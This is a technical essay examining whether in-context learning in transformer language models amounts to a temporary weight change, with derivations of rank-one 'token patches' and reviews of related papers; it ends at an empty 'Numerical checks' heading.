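# In-Context Learning as a Temporary Change of Weights: The Claim, the Mathematics and the Tests

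## What a prompt changes and what training changes

A large language model predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Its predictions depend on its weights, the many numbers that training has adjusted, and on the prompt, the text that a user supplies. In-context learning happens when something in the prompt, such as an instruction or a few worked examples, improves the model's performance at a task without changing its weights. Many researchers describe this effect as if the prompt changed the weights for as long as it is present. To judge that description, we need to know how a model computes an output, which of the numbers involved are weights, and how training would have changed them.

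A prompt consists of a context and a query. The context, written $C$, is the text that comes before the query, such as instructions, examples or documents. The query, written $x$, is the input whose output we study, with or without the context in front of it.

### One token through a transformer

Most large language models are transformers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for translation, with an encoder that processed the source sentence and a decoder that produced the target sentence one piece at a time. Many later language models, including OpenAI's GPT-3, have only the decoder. GPT-3 is a convenient example because its dimensions are public. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports 175 billion weights in 96 layers. Today's leading models have more than a trillion weights, according to *LoRA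 Without Regret*, a post from the AI company Thinking Machines, but the basic parts are still the ones described here.

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A table of weights assigns each token a vector, its embedding, which has 12,288 entries in GPT-3. The model also adds information about the token's position in the text. Each layer then computes an output from the current vector and adds it to that vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum of the embedding and the layer outputs the residual stream.

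Each layer adds to the sum twice. The first addition comes from attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and the second comes from a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron). GPT-3 normalises the vector before attention and again before the MLP, shifting and rescaling its entries to a standard average and spread.

Let $z_i$ be the normalised vector of token number $i$. Three weight matrices turn it into a query vector, a key vector and a value vector:

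$$q_i = W_Q z_i, \qquad k_i = W_K z_i, \qquad v_i = W_V z_i .$$

Every token has a query vector in this sense, and it should not be confused with the query $x$. The model then compares the query vector of token $i$ with the key vectors of all tokens up to and including $i$, and mixes their value vectors accordingly:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad a_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j .$$

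Here $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key vector, and $W_O$ is a fourth weight matrix, which transforms the result so that it can be added to the running sum. The middle formula is the softmax, which turns any list of scores into positive shares that add up to one. The restriction to $j \le i$, called the mask, keeps later tokens out of the computation for earlier ones.

Suppose three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0. The softmax gives them shares of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding a fourth token with a score of 2 changes the shares to about 0.40, 0.15, 0.05 and 0.40. The first three tokens' shares fall even though their scores stay the same. Extra text therefore affects the output both by adding its own value vectors and by reducing the shares of the other tokens.

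Each layer of GPT-3 runs 96 such computations in parallel and adds up the results. Each parallel unit, called an attention head, has its own smaller matrices and key vectors of length 128. Alternate layers restrict attention to nearby tokens, which saves computation.

The MLP comes next. It multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function $\varphi$ to each entry and multiplies by a second matrix:

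$$\mathrm{MLP}(z) = W_2\, \varphi(W_1 z + b_1) + b_2 .$$

In Vaswani and colleagues' version, $\varphi$ replaces negative entries with zero. In GPT-3, $W_1$ expands the vector from 12,288 entries to 49,152, and $W_2$ reduces it back to 12,288. Because the MLP's input is the running sum, $W_1$ acts directly on what attention has just added. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the last token's vector into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and another softmax turns those scores into probabilities for the next token.

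### Weights, activations and the key-value store

The weights are the entries of the embedding table, the matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$, $W_O$, $W_1$ and $W_2$ in every layer, and the final matrix, along with some small vectors such as $b_1$ and $b_2$. Training sets their values, which stay fixed during ordinary use. Nearly all the weights are in the layers. In GPT-3, each layer's attention matrices (all heads combined) and two MLP matrices have $12 \times 12{,}288^2$ entries, so the 96 layers contain about 174 billion of the model's 175 billion weights.

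All the other numbers are activations: the running sums, the query, key and value vectors, the shares $\alpha_{ij}$, and the intermediate entries of the MLP. The model computes them again for each input. The shares are activations because they depend on the text, although many authors call them "attention weights" and they multiply the value vectors much as a weight would.

Attention is the only one of these operations that carries information from one token to another. Vaswani and colleagues specify that the MLP acts on each position separately and identically, and the same is true of the normalisation and the embedding table. Elhage and colleagues give the example of a transformer with no layers, which can predict the next token only from the present one. At best, it can reproduce which tokens tend to follow which, as "Obama" follows "Barack". Apart from a small effect of position, a context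 therefore affects later tokens only through the key and value vectors of its own tokens. The context also pushes the query to a later position, which slightly changes the query's starting vector in models that add a position vector to the embedding. An experimenter can remove this difference by keeping the position numbers the same in both conditions.

Because of the mask, a context token's vectors never depend on later tokens, so the model can compute the context's keys and values once, store them, and reuse them for every later token. Engineers call this store the key-value cache. In GPT-3 it takes $2 \times 12{,}288 \times 96$ numbers for each token, or about 2.4 million. GPT-3 accepts at most 2,048 tokens, so a full cache would hold about 4.8 billion numbers. If the cache is emptied, the context has no further influence on what the model computes.

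### In-context learning in GPT-3

Brown and colleagues gave the first large demonstration of in-context learning. In one of their tasks, the model had to restore a word that had a random punctuation mark or space inserted between each pair of letters. The context contained solved examples such as "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n = succession". The query was a new garbled word followed by an equals sign, and the model had to continue the text with the original word. The test words came from the 10,000 most frequent English words of five to fourteen letters.

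Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 under three conditions. Given only a plain-language instruction (zero-shot), the model restored about 8% of the words. With one solved example (one-shot) it restored 45%, and with a hundred (few-shot) it restored 67%. Examples also improved English-to-French translation, but by less. The BLEU score, which measures overlap with human reference translations, rose from 25.2 with no examples to 28.3 with one and 32.6 with 64. The weights were the same in every condition because the researchers applied no gradient updates, the operation by which training changes weights.

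Examples do not always help. GPT-3 got under 1% correct when spelling reversed words the right way round, however many examples it had. On the original Winograd test, in which the model must decide what a pronoun refers to, it scored 88.3% with no examples, 89.7% with one and 88.6% with several, which is no clear gain. In the garbled-word task, larger models gained more from each additional example than smaller ones did.

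Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns a new task from the context or only recognises one that it met during training. For the letter puzzles they leaned towards learning, because the model could rarely solve them without examples and such artificial puzzles are unlikely to occur in ordinary text, but they could not confirm this. Sewon Min, who has studied which features of the examples matter, argues in The Gradient's *In-Context Learning, In Context* that learning requires gradient updates if it means gaining an ability that the model did not have before. In her view, the examples in a prompt mostly help to locate abilities that training had already produced. The question about weights arises on either view, because the examples change how the model responds to the same query.

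### What training does to the weights

Fine-tuning is the ordinary way to adapt a finished model to a task. One collects examples, typically thousands or more, and continues training on them until the weights have shifted. The tool is gradient descent. A loss function $L$ measures how wrong the model's outputs are, and its gradient $\nabla L$ gives the direction in which a small change of the weights would increase the loss fastest. One step moves the weights the opposite way,

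$$W' = W - \eta\, \nabla L(W),$$

where the small number $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the length of the step.

For example, suppose a model has a single weight $w$ and predicts $wu$ for an input $u$. If the loss is half the squared error, $\tfrac12 (wu - t)^2$, for a target $t$, the gradient is $(wu - t)u$. With $w = 1$, $u = 2$ and $t = 5$, the prediction is 2, which is 3 too low, and the gradient is $-6$. A step with $\eta = 0.1$ raises $w$ to 1.6, and the prediction rises to 3.2. Further steps would bring it closer to 5.

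When the weight is a matrix $W$ and the input and target are vectors, the same calculation gives

$$W' = W - \eta\,(Wu - t)\,u^{\top}.$$

The change is a column vector (the error) times a row vector (the input). A matrix of this form has rank one, the simplest kind of matrix apart from zero. Its effect on a later query $x$ follows at once:

$$W'x = Wx - \eta\,(u \cdot x)\,(Wu - t).$$

The output for $x$ changes in proportion to $u \cdot x$, the overlap between the new input and the training input $u$, so it stays the same when $x$ is at right angles to $u$. Training sets $W'$ once, and the same matrix then applies to every query $x$. A step on $n$ examples adds one outer product per example, so it changes the matrix by a term of rank at most $n$.

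Fine-tuning all of GPT-3 in this way yields a second set of 175 billion weights for each new task. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a much cheaper method, low-rank adaptation. It freezes the original matrix $W_0$ and trains only an addition to it,

$$W = W_0 + BA,$$

in which $B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows, so that the rank of the change cannot exceed $r$. For a square matrix of GPT-3's width, a change of rank one takes 24,576 numbers where a full change takes 151 million. On the tasks that Hu and colleagues tried with GPT-3, a rank of one or two was enough. With rank four, and with changes only to the query and value matrices, the file that one has to store for each task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

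Later work has qualified these results. According to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer*, LoRA does as well as full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning (training on rewards) even at small ranks, but it does worse when applied only to the attention matrices and not the MLPs, even with the same number of trainable weights. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that the two methods produce weight matrices with very different structures. Two models can thus do a task about equally well with quite different weights, so it is risky to infer a particular weight change from behaviour.

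A low-rank change is also easy to undo. Engineers can subtract $BA$ to restore the original matrix, then add a different product for another task. They therefore routinely make literal, temporary changes to weights.

### The same weights, a different model

A prompt does not change a model's weights. Yet GPT-3 restores 8% of garbled words without solved examples in its prompt and 67% with a hundred of them. One would expect a gain of that size from fine-tuning on the task, and someone who saw only the queries and answers might well conclude that the model had been fine-tuned.

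*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) starts from this puzzle and argues that the context's effect can be written as a change to the MLP weights. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (Yao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) likewise groups prompting with statistical methods that first map a context to adapted parameters and then predict with them. But a transformer processing a prompt has only its original parameters and a store of keys and values that disappears when the conversation ends.

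## Five versions of the claim

A prompt acts as a change of weights if the same model, with different weights and no context, would give the same output. Let $f_\theta(C, x)$ stand for the next-token probabilities that a model with weights $\theta$ computes from context $C$ and query $x$. The claim is then

$$f_\theta(C, x) = f_{\theta'}(x),$$

where $\theta'$ is another set of weights for the same architecture. Innocenti, in *In-Context Learning Demystified?*, a blog post about the work of Dherin and colleagues, writes the new weights as $\theta + \Delta\theta(C)$ and adds that this notation is "not quite accurate". One inaccuracy matters a great deal. The notation suggests a weight change that depends only on the context, but the change that Dherin and colleagues derive depends on the query as well. The equation can therefore express a weak claim or a strong one, depending on what $\theta'$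 may depend on and what else it must satisfy.

| Claim | $\theta'$ may depend on | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Per-query | the context and the query | The equation holds for that context and that query. |
| All-queries | the context only | The equation holds for every query, exactly or within a stated error. |
| Continuity | the context only | The all-queries claim holds, and small changes of context give small changes of $\theta'$. |
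| Training | the context only | The all-queries claim holds, and $\theta'$ is close to the weights that a training algorithm run on the context would produce. |
| Mechanism | whatever the model itself uses | The model's own computation forms and uses something that works as a weight change. |

Most of these claims need more detail before anyone can test them. The all-queries claim needs a specified set of queries and a measure of error. The continuity claim needs a measure of distance between contexts, and the distance between their tokens' embedding vectors is a natural choice. The training claim needs a particular algorithm, loss and number of steps.

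Whether the claim holds also depends on which weights may change. In *Exact Conversion of In-Context Learning to Model Weights in Linearized-Attention Transformers*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) studied the exact all-queries claim for attention without the softmax. They found that changing the existing key and value matrices cannot generally reproduce a context's effect, because any such matrices turn an input of zeros into zero, while the context's contribution is usually not zero. Adding a bias term to the layer to hold that contribution makes the equality exact.

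### Word pairs and a password

Suppose the context is "sea = mer, dog = chien, bread = pain" and the query is "fire =". The per-query claim requires only that some weights give the same probabilities for "fire =" alone as the original model gives with the context included. Weights that made the model answer "feu" to every input would satisfy it.

Under the all-queries claim, the same weights must also handle "house =" and every other word. If the queries include "Which word came first in the list?", the weights must store the word pairs as well as a tendency to translate into French. Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, ran a similar test on French-to-English translation in Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model. They computed a static patch, a single weight change meant to replace a prompt on all queries. The patched model reached 92.7% accuracy without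 the prompt, compared with 97.4% for the original model with it.

The continuity claim implies that replacing "dog" with a word whose embedding is very close would change $\theta'$ only slightly. The training claim implies that fine-tuning on the three pairs would produce weights similar to $\theta'$. This claim would be false if, for instance, fine-tuning mainly taught the model to repeat "mer", "chien" and "pain". To support the mechanism claim, one would have to find something the model computes internally from the pairs and applies to "fire" as it would apply a changed weight matrix.

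Now suppose the context gives a password of 20 random letters and digits, and the query asks for it. The model cannot have learned a random password during training, as it may have learned to translate. With 62 possible characters there are about $7 \times 10^{35}$ passwords, and each requires a different $\theta'$ because the correct answer is different. A password carries only about 119 bits of information, so storing it is not hard. It is harder to make the changed weights also give the prompted model's answers to "What is the third character?" and "Spell the password backwards" while leaving unrelated answers unchanged.

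An average error can hide a failure. If one query in 10,000 concerns the password, a weight change that loses the password completely can still match the prompted model on 99.99% of queries. A fair test would score the password queries separately.

The closest experiment is again by Mazzawi and colleagues, who made up small dictionaries of keys and values and tried to move them from the prompt into the weights. The prompted model always retrieved the right value. The patched model did too for dictionaries of up to four entries, but its accuracy fell to 98% with 16 entries and 91% with 32. The patch had therefore added new information to the weights, but accuracy fell much further when the questions were worded differently from those used to compute the patch.

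Changing one character of the password changes the correct answer. This is consistent with the continuity claim because the embeddings of two different characters are some distance apart. A training claim about a single small gradient step looks doubtful, since such a step would make the password only slightly more likely, while the prompt can make it almost certain. A simple alternative explanation to the mechanism claim is that attention can copy the password's tokens from the context into the answer without forming anything like a weight change.

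### Which claims imply which

The exact all-queries claim implies the per-query claim, because weights that work for every query work for each one, but the reverse does not hold. Suppose a toy model has two weights, $a$ and $b$, and outputs $a h_1 + b h_2$ for an input $(h_1, h_2)$. With the context in place, the output is 7 for the input $(1, 2)$ and 1 for the input $(1, 0)$. Many choices of $a$ and $b$ reproduce either output alone, but only $a = 1$, $b = 3$ reproduces both. If the output for $(0, 1)$ is 5, no choice reproduces all three, so the all-queries claim is false even though the per-query claim is true.

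Dherin and colleagues note that their weight change depends on the query, and take this to suggest that no single change can represent a context exactly in a general transformer block. Their conclusion may be right, but it does not follow from the dependence alone. Starting from $a = b = 0$, the smallest change that gives 7 for $(1, 2)$ is $a = 1.4$, $b = 2.8$, and the smallest change that gives 1 for $(1, 0)$ is $a = 1$, $b = 0$. These changes differ, but $a = 1$, $b = 3$ works for both inputs. To refute the all-queries claim, one has to show that no single change works for every query.

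The continuity and training claims both imply the all-queries claim, at least within the stated error, but the all-queries claim implies neither of them. Suitable weights might exist for every context without any continuous way of choosing them, and they might be far from any weights training would produce.

The training claim implies the continuity claim if the loss is smooth, the number of gradient steps is fixed, and the effective weights exactly equal the trained weights. The trained weights then vary continuously with the training examples, so the effective weights do too. If the effective weights are only close to the trained weights, they can still jump within the permitted distance. The continuity claim does not imply the training claim, because weights can vary continuously without resembling the result of any training.

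None of the other claims implies the mechanism claim, because different computations can produce the same outputs. The mechanism claim implies the all-queries claim only if the model forms the weight change from the context alone and the context has no other influence on the output. A model might break the second condition by forming something like a weight change in one layer and copying tokens directly from the context in another.

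### Why the per-query claim is nearly free

The final layer of GPT-3 is enough to show how little the per-query claim requires. Run the model on the query without the context. Let $r$ be the running sum just before the last MLP, and let $h$ be the vector of 49,152 entries that this MLP multiplies by $W_2$. Then run the model with the context and call the final running sum $z_C$. To obtain $z_C$ without the context, one needs a new matrix $W_2'$ with

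$$W_2'\, h = z_C - r - b_2 .$$

This is a system of 12,288 equations in about 604 million unknowns, and it has infinitely many solutions unless $h$ is zero. The argument does not depend on what the context contains, so it applies equally to a prompt that makes the model's answers worse.

A single matrix $W_2'$ can match up to 49,152 queries exactly, as long as their vectors $h$ are linearly independent (none of them is a weighted sum of the others). Agreement on thousands of queries is therefore weak evidence for the all-queries claim if the researchers used those same queries to compute the weights, so the claim has to be tested on other queries.

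Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this freedom in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, calling the equations "highly underdetermined". They note that in theory the last layer alone could absorb the context, although this causes practical problems. However, if a block rescales its MLP's output to a fixed length and has no trainable scale afterwards, that output may be unable to reach the required vector. Goldwaser and colleagues prove this but know of no real model with that design.

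Dherin and colleagues note that their theorem also holds when another kind of layer that can read a context, such as a recurrent network, replaces attention. In their experiments, the weight changes stabilized as the context grew with attention but not with a recurrent layer. The equality held in both cases, so it cannot explain why transformers are better at in-context learning, and any explanation has to come from the behavior of the weight changes.

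A training claim can be trivial in a similar way. Dherin and colleagues consider the matrices $W_0, W_1, W_2, \dots$ that correspond to longer and longer parts of the context, and show that gradient descent can produce them in order. For each step they use the loss

$$L_i(W) = \operatorname{trace}(\Delta_i^{\top} W),$$

which multiplies the matching entries of $\Delta_i$ and $W$ and adds up the products. Its gradient is always $\Delta_i$, and they define $\Delta_i$ as a multiple of $W_i - W_{i+1}$, so that a gradient step leads from $W_i$ to $W_{i+1}$. This would work for any sequence of matrices, even a random one. Goldwaser and colleagues cite the construction as a sign that the weight changes are more than an algebraic rearrangement. But a loss defined from the steps themselves cannot show that the steps amount to learning. One has to choose the loss beforehand, for example the prediction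 error on the examples in the context.

### Many sets of weights for one function

Even if we knew the output for every query, we would not know the weights. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) defines a parameter symmetry as a transformation of the weights that leaves a network's output the same for every input. One example is reordering the hidden units of an MLP, which means applying the same reordering to the rows of $W_1$, the entries of $b_1$ and the columns of $W_2$. The number of possible orders for the hidden units in one layer of GPT-3 has more than 209,000 digits.

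Another symmetry multiplies a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number $\alpha$ and divides its outgoing weights by $\alpha$. As *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) explains, this leaves the network's output unchanged if the nonlinear function satisfies $\varphi(\alpha z) = \alpha\varphi(z)$. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, satisfies this condition, but the smoother function in GPT-3 does not.

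Attention has its own symmetries, according to *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026). One can reorder the heads, or multiply a head's query matrix by any invertible matrix and adjust its key matrix to compensate. Some methods of encoding token positions restrict the second kind of change.

For example, a single ReLU unit with an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 3 computes $3\varphi(2x) = 6\varphi(x)$. Weights of 1 and 6 give the same function, but the average of the two pairs, 1.5 and 4.5, gives $6.75\varphi(x)$. So two sets of weights can be far apart and compute the same function, while their average computes a different one. A large distance between the effective weights and the fine-tuned weights is therefore evidence against the training claim only after one has allowed for such symmetries.

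According to the survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), some ReLU networks have hidden symmetries beyond reordering and rescaling, while others have only those two. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) gives conditions under which a network's function determines its weights apart from these two operations. In such cases, matching the network's outputs on every input leaves far less freedom in choosing the weights than matching its output on one. These results are for plain feedforward networks and do not carry over directly to transformers that read text.

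Researchers therefore need a rule for choosing among the possible weight changes. Dherin and colleagues choose the change whose squared entries have the smallest sum, which for a single query and a single matrix gives a unique answer of rank one. Goldwaser and colleagues also prefer changes of rank one, but they spread them over all the layers and favour changes to matrices over changes to vectors. These rules are reasonable, but they do not come from the model. The low rank is partly a result of the rule, since adding any matrix that sends the query's vector to zero gives another valid change, usually of higher rank. The continuity claim needs no such rule because it only requires that some choice of weights is continuous.

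### Answers of several tokens

The equation at the start of this section concerns a single next token, but a password usually takes several. The model adds each token it produces to the text and computes the next one from the longer input, so the per-query claim allows a different set of weights at every step. Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extend the result of Dherin and colleagues to every token position and find that different positions need different weight changes. They leave multi-token answers to future work. Goldwaser and colleagues generate longer texts, but they recompute the weights for each new token from the prompt and the tokens generated so far. If a weight change computed for one token is kept for later tokens, the attention values of the newly generated tokens disrupt the match.

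For a single set of weights to reproduce an answer $y_1, \dots, y_T$, it must satisfy

$$f_{\theta'}(x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}) = f_\theta(C, x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}) \quad \text{for } t = 1, \dots, T.$$

This is the all-queries claim restricted to a short list of queries, each consisting of $x$ and the answer so far. If the answer is known in advance, even this version is nearly trivial to satisfy, by the same argument about the last layer. A weight change could therefore reproduce the whole password and still fail when the query asks for its third character.

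Small errors matter more in long answers. If a model has a 99% chance of getting each token right, and the errors are independent, it gets a whole 20-token sequence right only about 82% of the time.

### What would make the description useful

Storing a context's effect as a weight change could save memory. For GPT-3, a rank-one change to $W_1$ and a change to $b_2$ in every layer would take about 7.1 million numbers, as much as the key-value cache for three tokens. If one such change worked for all queries, it could replace a long prompt and take much less memory. An unrestricted change to $W_1$ in every layer would take about 58 billion numbers, far more than the 4.8 billion in a full cache. A weight change that has to be recomputed for each query saves no memory, because computing it requires the context.

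It could also predict how the prompted model will answer new queries. To check this, researchers would have to compute $\theta'$ from one set of queries and test it on others, including queries that differ in wording and purpose. The dictionary patches of Mazzawi and colleagues passed only part of such a test.

Finally, the claim could be a true account of how the model works. Goldwaser and colleagues caution that a transformer need not carry out the learning algorithm their weight changes describe, even though the equality is exact. Better evidence would come from finding a weight-like object among the activations, altering it, and checking whether the answers to later queries change as predicted. In attention without the softmax, an obvious candidate is the sum of products of the context's key and value vectors, which Chen and colleagues call the key-value matrix. The layer multiplies each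 later query vector by this matrix. With the softmax, the share of attention each context token receives depends on the query token, so the context's contribution no longer reduces to one fixed matrix of this kind.

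## An exact weight change for one query

Dherin and colleagues derived an explicit formula for changed weights that reproduce a context's effect on a single query token, the last token in the text. If a question has several tokens, the earlier ones can stay in the input or count as part of the context.

### Deriving the token patch

We begin with a simplified transformer block whose MLP receives only the attention output. Let $a$ be the attention output for the query token without the context and $a_C$ the output with it. The context shifts this output by $\delta = a_C - a$. The MLP multiplies its input by its first weight matrix $W$ and adds the bias $b_1$. Let $F$ be everything the block does afterwards. The block's output is then $F(Wa_C + b_1)$ with the context and $F(Wa + b_1)$ without it.

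The two outputs agree if a changed matrix $W + \Delta W$ does to $a$ what $W$ does to $a_C$:

$$(W + \Delta W)\,a = W a_C, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \Delta W\, a = W\delta .$$

The solution that Dherin and colleagues chose is

$$\Delta W = \frac{(W\delta)\,a^{\top}}{\lVert a \rVert^2}.$$

Multiplying both sides by $a$ confirms this. Since $a^{\top}a = \lVert a \rVert^2$, the right-hand side becomes $W\delta$, as required. $F$ then receives the same input it would have received with the context, so the outputs are the same regardless of which nonlinear function the MLP uses. The only condition is that $a$ is not zero, because every matrix maps the zero vector to zero.

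This $\Delta W$ is the token patch, a weight change computed for one context and one query token. It has rank one because it is a column vector, $W\delta$, times a row vector, $a^{\top}$. Both vectors depend on the query, since the row vector is the query token's own attention output and the column vector contains $\delta$, which depends on the query token's attention weights on the context tokens.

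Many other matrices satisfy $\Delta W\, a = W\delta$, but the token patch has the smallest Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. To see why, take one row of $\Delta W$ at a time. The equation fixes the row's inner product with $a$. Any part of the row at right angles to $a$ makes the row longer without contributing to that product, so the shortest possible row is a multiple of $a$. If every row is a multiple of $a$, the matrix has rank one. Dherin and colleagues prove the same result with Lagrange multipliers, and also show that every rank-one solution has the form

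$$\Delta W = \frac{(W\delta)\,w^{\top}}{w \cdot a}$$

for some vector $w$ with $w \cdot a \neq 0$. The norm is smallest when $w$ is a multiple of $a$.

The formula also works when we move only part of the context into the weights. We could, for instance, move the worked examples and leave an instruction in the prompt. Then $a$ is the attention output with the instruction alone, and $\delta$ is the further shift that the examples cause.

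### A worked example

Suppose that

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad a = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad a_C = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The shift is $\delta = (1, -1)$, so $W\delta = (1, -2)$. The squared length of $a$ is 2, which gives

$$\Delta W = \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ -1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

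The original matrix with the context gives $Wa_C = (2, 0)$, and the patched matrix without the context gives the same result, $(1.5 + 0.5,\; -1 + 1) = (2, 0)$.

Another query has attention output $a' = (1, -1)$ without the context. Because $\Delta W a' = 0$, the patched matrix returns $(1, -2)$ for this query, the same as $W$ without the context. But the context would normally shift this query's attention output too. If the shift were again $(1, -1)$, the correct result would be $W(2, -2) = (2, -4)$.

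For any other query, the patch adds

$$\Delta W\, a' = \frac{a \cdot a'}{\lVert a \rVert^2}\; W\delta .$$

Applied to a different query, a token patch adds the original query's correction, scaled by the overlap between the two queries. In a space of 12,288 dimensions, the width of GPT-3, two vectors with random directions are almost at right angles, with a cosine usually within 0.02 of zero. If queries pointed in random directions, a patch made for one would barely affect another. The activations of a trained model do not point in random directions, so one has to measure how much a patch affects other queries.

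A larger change can be more useful than the smallest one. Choosing $w = (1, 0)$ gives another rank-one solution with a larger norm, but it is correct for both queries if the context shifts both by $(1, -1)$. Dherin and colleagues also describe a solution that removes the context's tokens one at a time, starting with the first, and compensates for each removal with a patch. With a context of two tokens, for example, removing the first might move the attention output for the original query from $(2, 0)$ to $(1, 0)$, and removing the second might then move it to $(1, 1)$. The two patches would add up to a change of rank two.

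| Weight change | Matrix $\Delta W$ | Norm | Result for $a = (1, 1)$ | Result for $a' = (1, -1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | zero | 0 | (1, 2) | (1, −2) |
| Token patch | rows (0.5, 0.5) and (−1, −1) | 1.58 | (2, 0) | (1, −2) |
| Rank one, with $w = (1, 0)$ | rows (1, 0) and (−2, 0) | 2.24 | (2, 0) | (2, −4) |
| One context token at a time | rows (1, 0) and (−1, −1) | 1.73 | (2, 0) | (2, −2) |

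All three changes are exact for the original query, but they give three different results for the other one.

### Skip connections, normalisation and depth

In a real transformer block the running sum also passes around the MLP unchanged, a bypass known as a skip connection. Let $r$ and $r_C$ be the running sums just after attention, without and with the context, and let $z$ and $z_C$ be their normalised versions, which the MLP receives. With the context, the block's output is

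$$r_C + W_2\,\varphi(W z_C + b_1) + b_2 .$$

A patch to $W$ can make the MLP compute what it would have computed with the context, but the first term would still be $r$ instead of $r_C$. The simplest remedy is to add the missing difference to the last bias:

$$\Delta W = \frac{W(z_C - z)\,z^{\top}}{\lVert z \rVert^2}, \qquad \Delta b_2 = r_C - r .$$

The bias change weakens the guarantee about vectors at right angles, because a bias acts on every input alike. In the worked example, without normalisation, $\Delta b_2$ would be $(1, -1)$. The matrix patch would still have no effect on the query with $a' = (1, -1)$, but the bias change would shift that query's output by $(1, -1)$. Dherin and colleagues point out that changing this bias is equivalent to adding a vector to the model's activations, which other researchers do to steer models.

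Innocenti and Achour corrected an earlier version of the skip-connection formula, which had left the query token's running sum out of the MLP's input. Their version also covers blocks that normalise the vector before attention and before the MLP, as in GPT-3. The 2026 revision by Dherin and colleagues also includes the running sum, but its formula is for blocks that normalise after each addition, as in the original transformer.

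Innocenti and Achour extend the equality to other positions in the text, but they still start from the query token's vector, even when reproducing the block's output for a context token. If the context contains "dog" and the query is "fire", the weight change for the position of "dog" makes the block turn the vector for "fire" into the output for "dog". The weight change must therefore make up for a different input token as well as the missing context. Treating "dog" as the query and the tokens before it as its context would separate the two effects.

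For a stack of blocks, one computes the patches from the bottom up. The query token enters the first block as the same vector with or without the context, apart from any effect of its position. A patch makes the first block's output equal to what it would be with the context, so the next block also receives the correct vector and needs only its own patch. Repeating this for every block makes the final output exactly match the output with the context. Goldwaser and colleagues turn this argument into an algorithm that first runs the original model with the context and records every block's output for the query token. It then runs the model without the context and patches each block in turn to produce the recorded output. It computes each patch from the actual output of the patched blocks below, so the patch also corrects their rounding errors.

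### Gated, bias-free and mixture-of-experts blocks

Many recent models have no bias $b_2$ to absorb the difference $r_C - r$. Goldwaser and colleagues therefore asked what a block needs for an exact patch to exist, and found two sufficient conditions, one for the inner part of the MLP and one for the outer part:

- The inner part is input-controllable if, for any change from one non-zero input to another, some change to its weights has the same effect on its output.
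- The outer part is output-controllable if, for any non-zero input, some change to its weights adds any desired vector to its output.

Given both properties, the proof first changes the inner weights so that the MLP's intermediate activations equal those with the context, then changes the outer weights so that they add $r_C - r$.

The inner step works whenever the MLP starts by multiplying its input by one or more matrices. For example, the gated MLP in Google's Gemma models multiplies its input by two matrices, $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$, applies a nonlinear function to the first result, and then multiplies the two results entry by entry. Each matrix gets its own rank-one patch, computed with the same formula as before.

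The outer step depends on the design. In Llama and Falcon, the MLP ends with a matrix. If $y$ is the vector that this matrix multiplies, the rank-one change

$$\frac{(r_C - r)\,y^{\top}}{\lVert y \rVert^2}$$

adds the required vector. Gemma normalises the result of its last matrix again and then multiplies each entry by a trainable number from a scale vector $m$. To add $r_C - r$ at that point, one divides each of its entries by the matching entry of the normalised output and adds the quotients to $m$. This requires every entry of the normalised output to be non-zero. Small entries cause trouble even then. If an entry has to rise by 0.5 and its normalised value is 0.001, its scale has to rise by 500. Such divisions also matter for the continuity claim.

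A mixture-of-experts block contains several MLPs, called experts. For each token, a router selects a few experts and assigns each a gate value that multiplies its output. Goldwaser and colleagues add $(r_C - r)/S$ to each active expert's output, where $S$ is the sum of the gate values. If the gate values are 0.6 and 0.2, each expert adds 1.25 times the required vector $r_C - r$, and after gating the additions sum to exactly $r_C - r$. The router receives the same input as the experts, so its matrix also needs a patch if it is to select the same experts as it would with the context.

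In GPT-J, attention and the MLP run in parallel on the same input. The context therefore does not reach the MLP within a block, so only the outer change is necessary.

Output control fails if a block normalises the MLP's output and then multiplies it by a fixed scale. Suppose the vectors have two entries and the fixed scale is 1. RMSNorm, which Gemma uses, then gives every output a length of $\sqrt{2}$. If the output is $(1, 1)$ and the context requires adding $(0.5, 0)$, the target is $(1.5, 1)$, which has a length of about 1.8, so no change to the weights before the normalisation can reach it. The proof by Goldwaser and colleagues uses a more general bound. With $d$ entries and a largest scale of $m_{\max}$, the output can move by at most $2\sqrt{d}\,m_{\max}$, whereas the shift from attention has no such limit.

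### Numerical checks

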